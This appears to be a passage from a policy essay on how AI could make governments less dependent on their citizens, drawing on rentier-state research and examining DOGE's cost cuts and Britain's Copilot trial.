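States depend on their citizens to pay most of the taxes, largely without force, and to staff the offices and the army. The need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers encouraged governments to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs police who will obey him, and they may hesitate to harm the people they grew up with. If AI produces the taxable income, does the office work and patrols the streets, a government loses much less by ignoring its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance could stop protests before they begin.

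They compare such a government to a "rentier state", one that lives mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Its rulers don't need taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Irwin and colleagues draw the same parallel but exaggerate when they write that most citizens of states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Gulf monarchies have used part of their oil money to give citizens free health care, public jobs and freedom from income tax, though they have given them little say in how the money is spent.

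Researchers also disagree about whether oil makes governments less democratic. Michael Ross found in 2001, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, that it does. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that oil does not generally lead to dictatorship. Countries that struck oil often had weak institutions already, while Norway had strong institutions and remained a democracy. The comparison with oil gives more reason to worry about AI in states where citizens already have little power than in established democracies.

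AI might make rulers less dependent on their people than oil does, because an oil state still needs human police and clerks, whom AI could replace too. It would also be hard to tax AI companies heavily and share the money without making people newly dependent on the state. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people who live on payments from the state have less influence over it than people whose taxes support it.

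All of this gives rulers more discretion, but the slack argument predicts that they will have less. A monarch with oil and obedient police can choose among more goals than a prime minister who faces an election and a budget deficit. Under the value erosion that Dafoe described in 2020, a government would lack the resources to pursue its goals, whereas in the disempowerment argument it has the resources but less reason to choose the goals its citizens want.

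Both could happen if foreign competition tightened while states came to depend less on their citizens. *Anarchy as Architect*, by Morgan MacInnes and others (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), comes close to this argument. Kulveit and colleagues quote its claim that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". The article argues that a seemingly beneficial technology can reduce well-being by making unequal kinds of state more competitive. If a state that ignores its people can field a better army than one that looks after them, the second state has to become more like the first or accept being weaker.

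| | Little pressure from other states | Strong pressure from other states |
|---|---|---|
| **The ruler needs citizens** | Costa Rica after 1948 could put money into schools | Japan after 1853 had to educate and conscript its people |
| **The ruler hardly needs citizens** | An oil monarchy with a foreign protector can be generous or cruel | A state run by AI would do whatever kept it strong |

Only the bottom right corner combines the two dangers. Competition would leave a ruler there little discretion, and the goals it imposed on him would not include his people's welfare. No state has been in that position, because every government so far has needed human soldiers and workers when under threat. If its rivals were less threatening, the same AI would put the state in the bottom left corner, where the outcome depends on the ruler's choices.

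*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) warns that AI could make a government despotic by strengthening its surveillance and control, or that a government could lose so much legitimacy that it hardly functions. It is an open question which outcome is more likely in a given country. A government that falls far behind its citizens and companies in using AI would lose discretion even if no foreign rival threatened it.

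### Two efficiency drives

Governments have begun to use AI to cut costs. A prominent attempt was the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in January 2025 with Elon Musk as its public face. Musk had talked of saving $2 trillion, but DOGE eventually claimed $214 billion in savings on its website.

Politico checked $32.7 billion in savings that DOGE claimed from canceled contracts up to July 2025 and found that only about $1.4 billion was real. Total federal spending rose by about 4 percent in the 2025 fiscal year, to about $7 trillion, largely because of interest, pensions and health care, which DOGE hardly touched.

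DOGE cut staff far more successfully than spending. According to the government's personnel chief, about 317,000 federal employees left in 2025 and about 68,000 joined. Most of this did not require AI, but DOGE did use it at the Department of Veterans Affairs. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE programmer had used a language model to mark contracts that the department could cancel. The model processed only the first 10,000 characters of each contract and sometimes produced a made-up contract value. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and the department had canceled at least two dozen of them by then, including one for maintaining a gene sequencing machine used in cancer research. The model could not take the machine's purpose into account unless the opening pages explained it.

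Some cuts probably reduced the money available for any goal. The Treasury's inspector general for tax found that the Internal Revenue Service had lost about a quarter of its 103,000 employees by May 2025. William Boning and colleagues had estimated that each extra dollar spent auditing the top tenth of earners brings in more than $12. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that better technology and AI would keep collections up. If they don't, the government will lose more in taxes than it saves in salaries.

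DOGE's savings didn't give agencies new room to pursue their own goals either. Congress decides what federal money is for, so an agency that cancels a contract generally can't redirect the savings, and Politico noted that the money would not reduce the deficit unless Congress acted. The president did gain discretion. In March 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that the administration had canceled 83 percent of the foreign aid agency's programs. Those programs mostly served people who could not vote in American elections or take their business elsewhere, like Gruber's uninsured patients, but no rival state had forced the cut. The Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, found in several other cases that the administration had illegally withheld money Congress had told it to spend.

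In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, for three months. They reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, which adds up to the working time of nearly 1,200 people. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial with 1,000 licenses and found no firm evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. Danish chatbot users likewise reported gains that were hard to find in their organizations' results.

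Staff may not keep that time for long. In March 2025 the British government told departments to cut their administrative budgets by 15 percent by the end of the decade, which would save more than £2 billion a year, and said the money would go to front-line services. If departments rely on those 26 minutes to meet the target, ministers will decide how to spend the savings. A caseworker who had been using the time on her slowest cases could then lose it unless ministers chose to fund that work.
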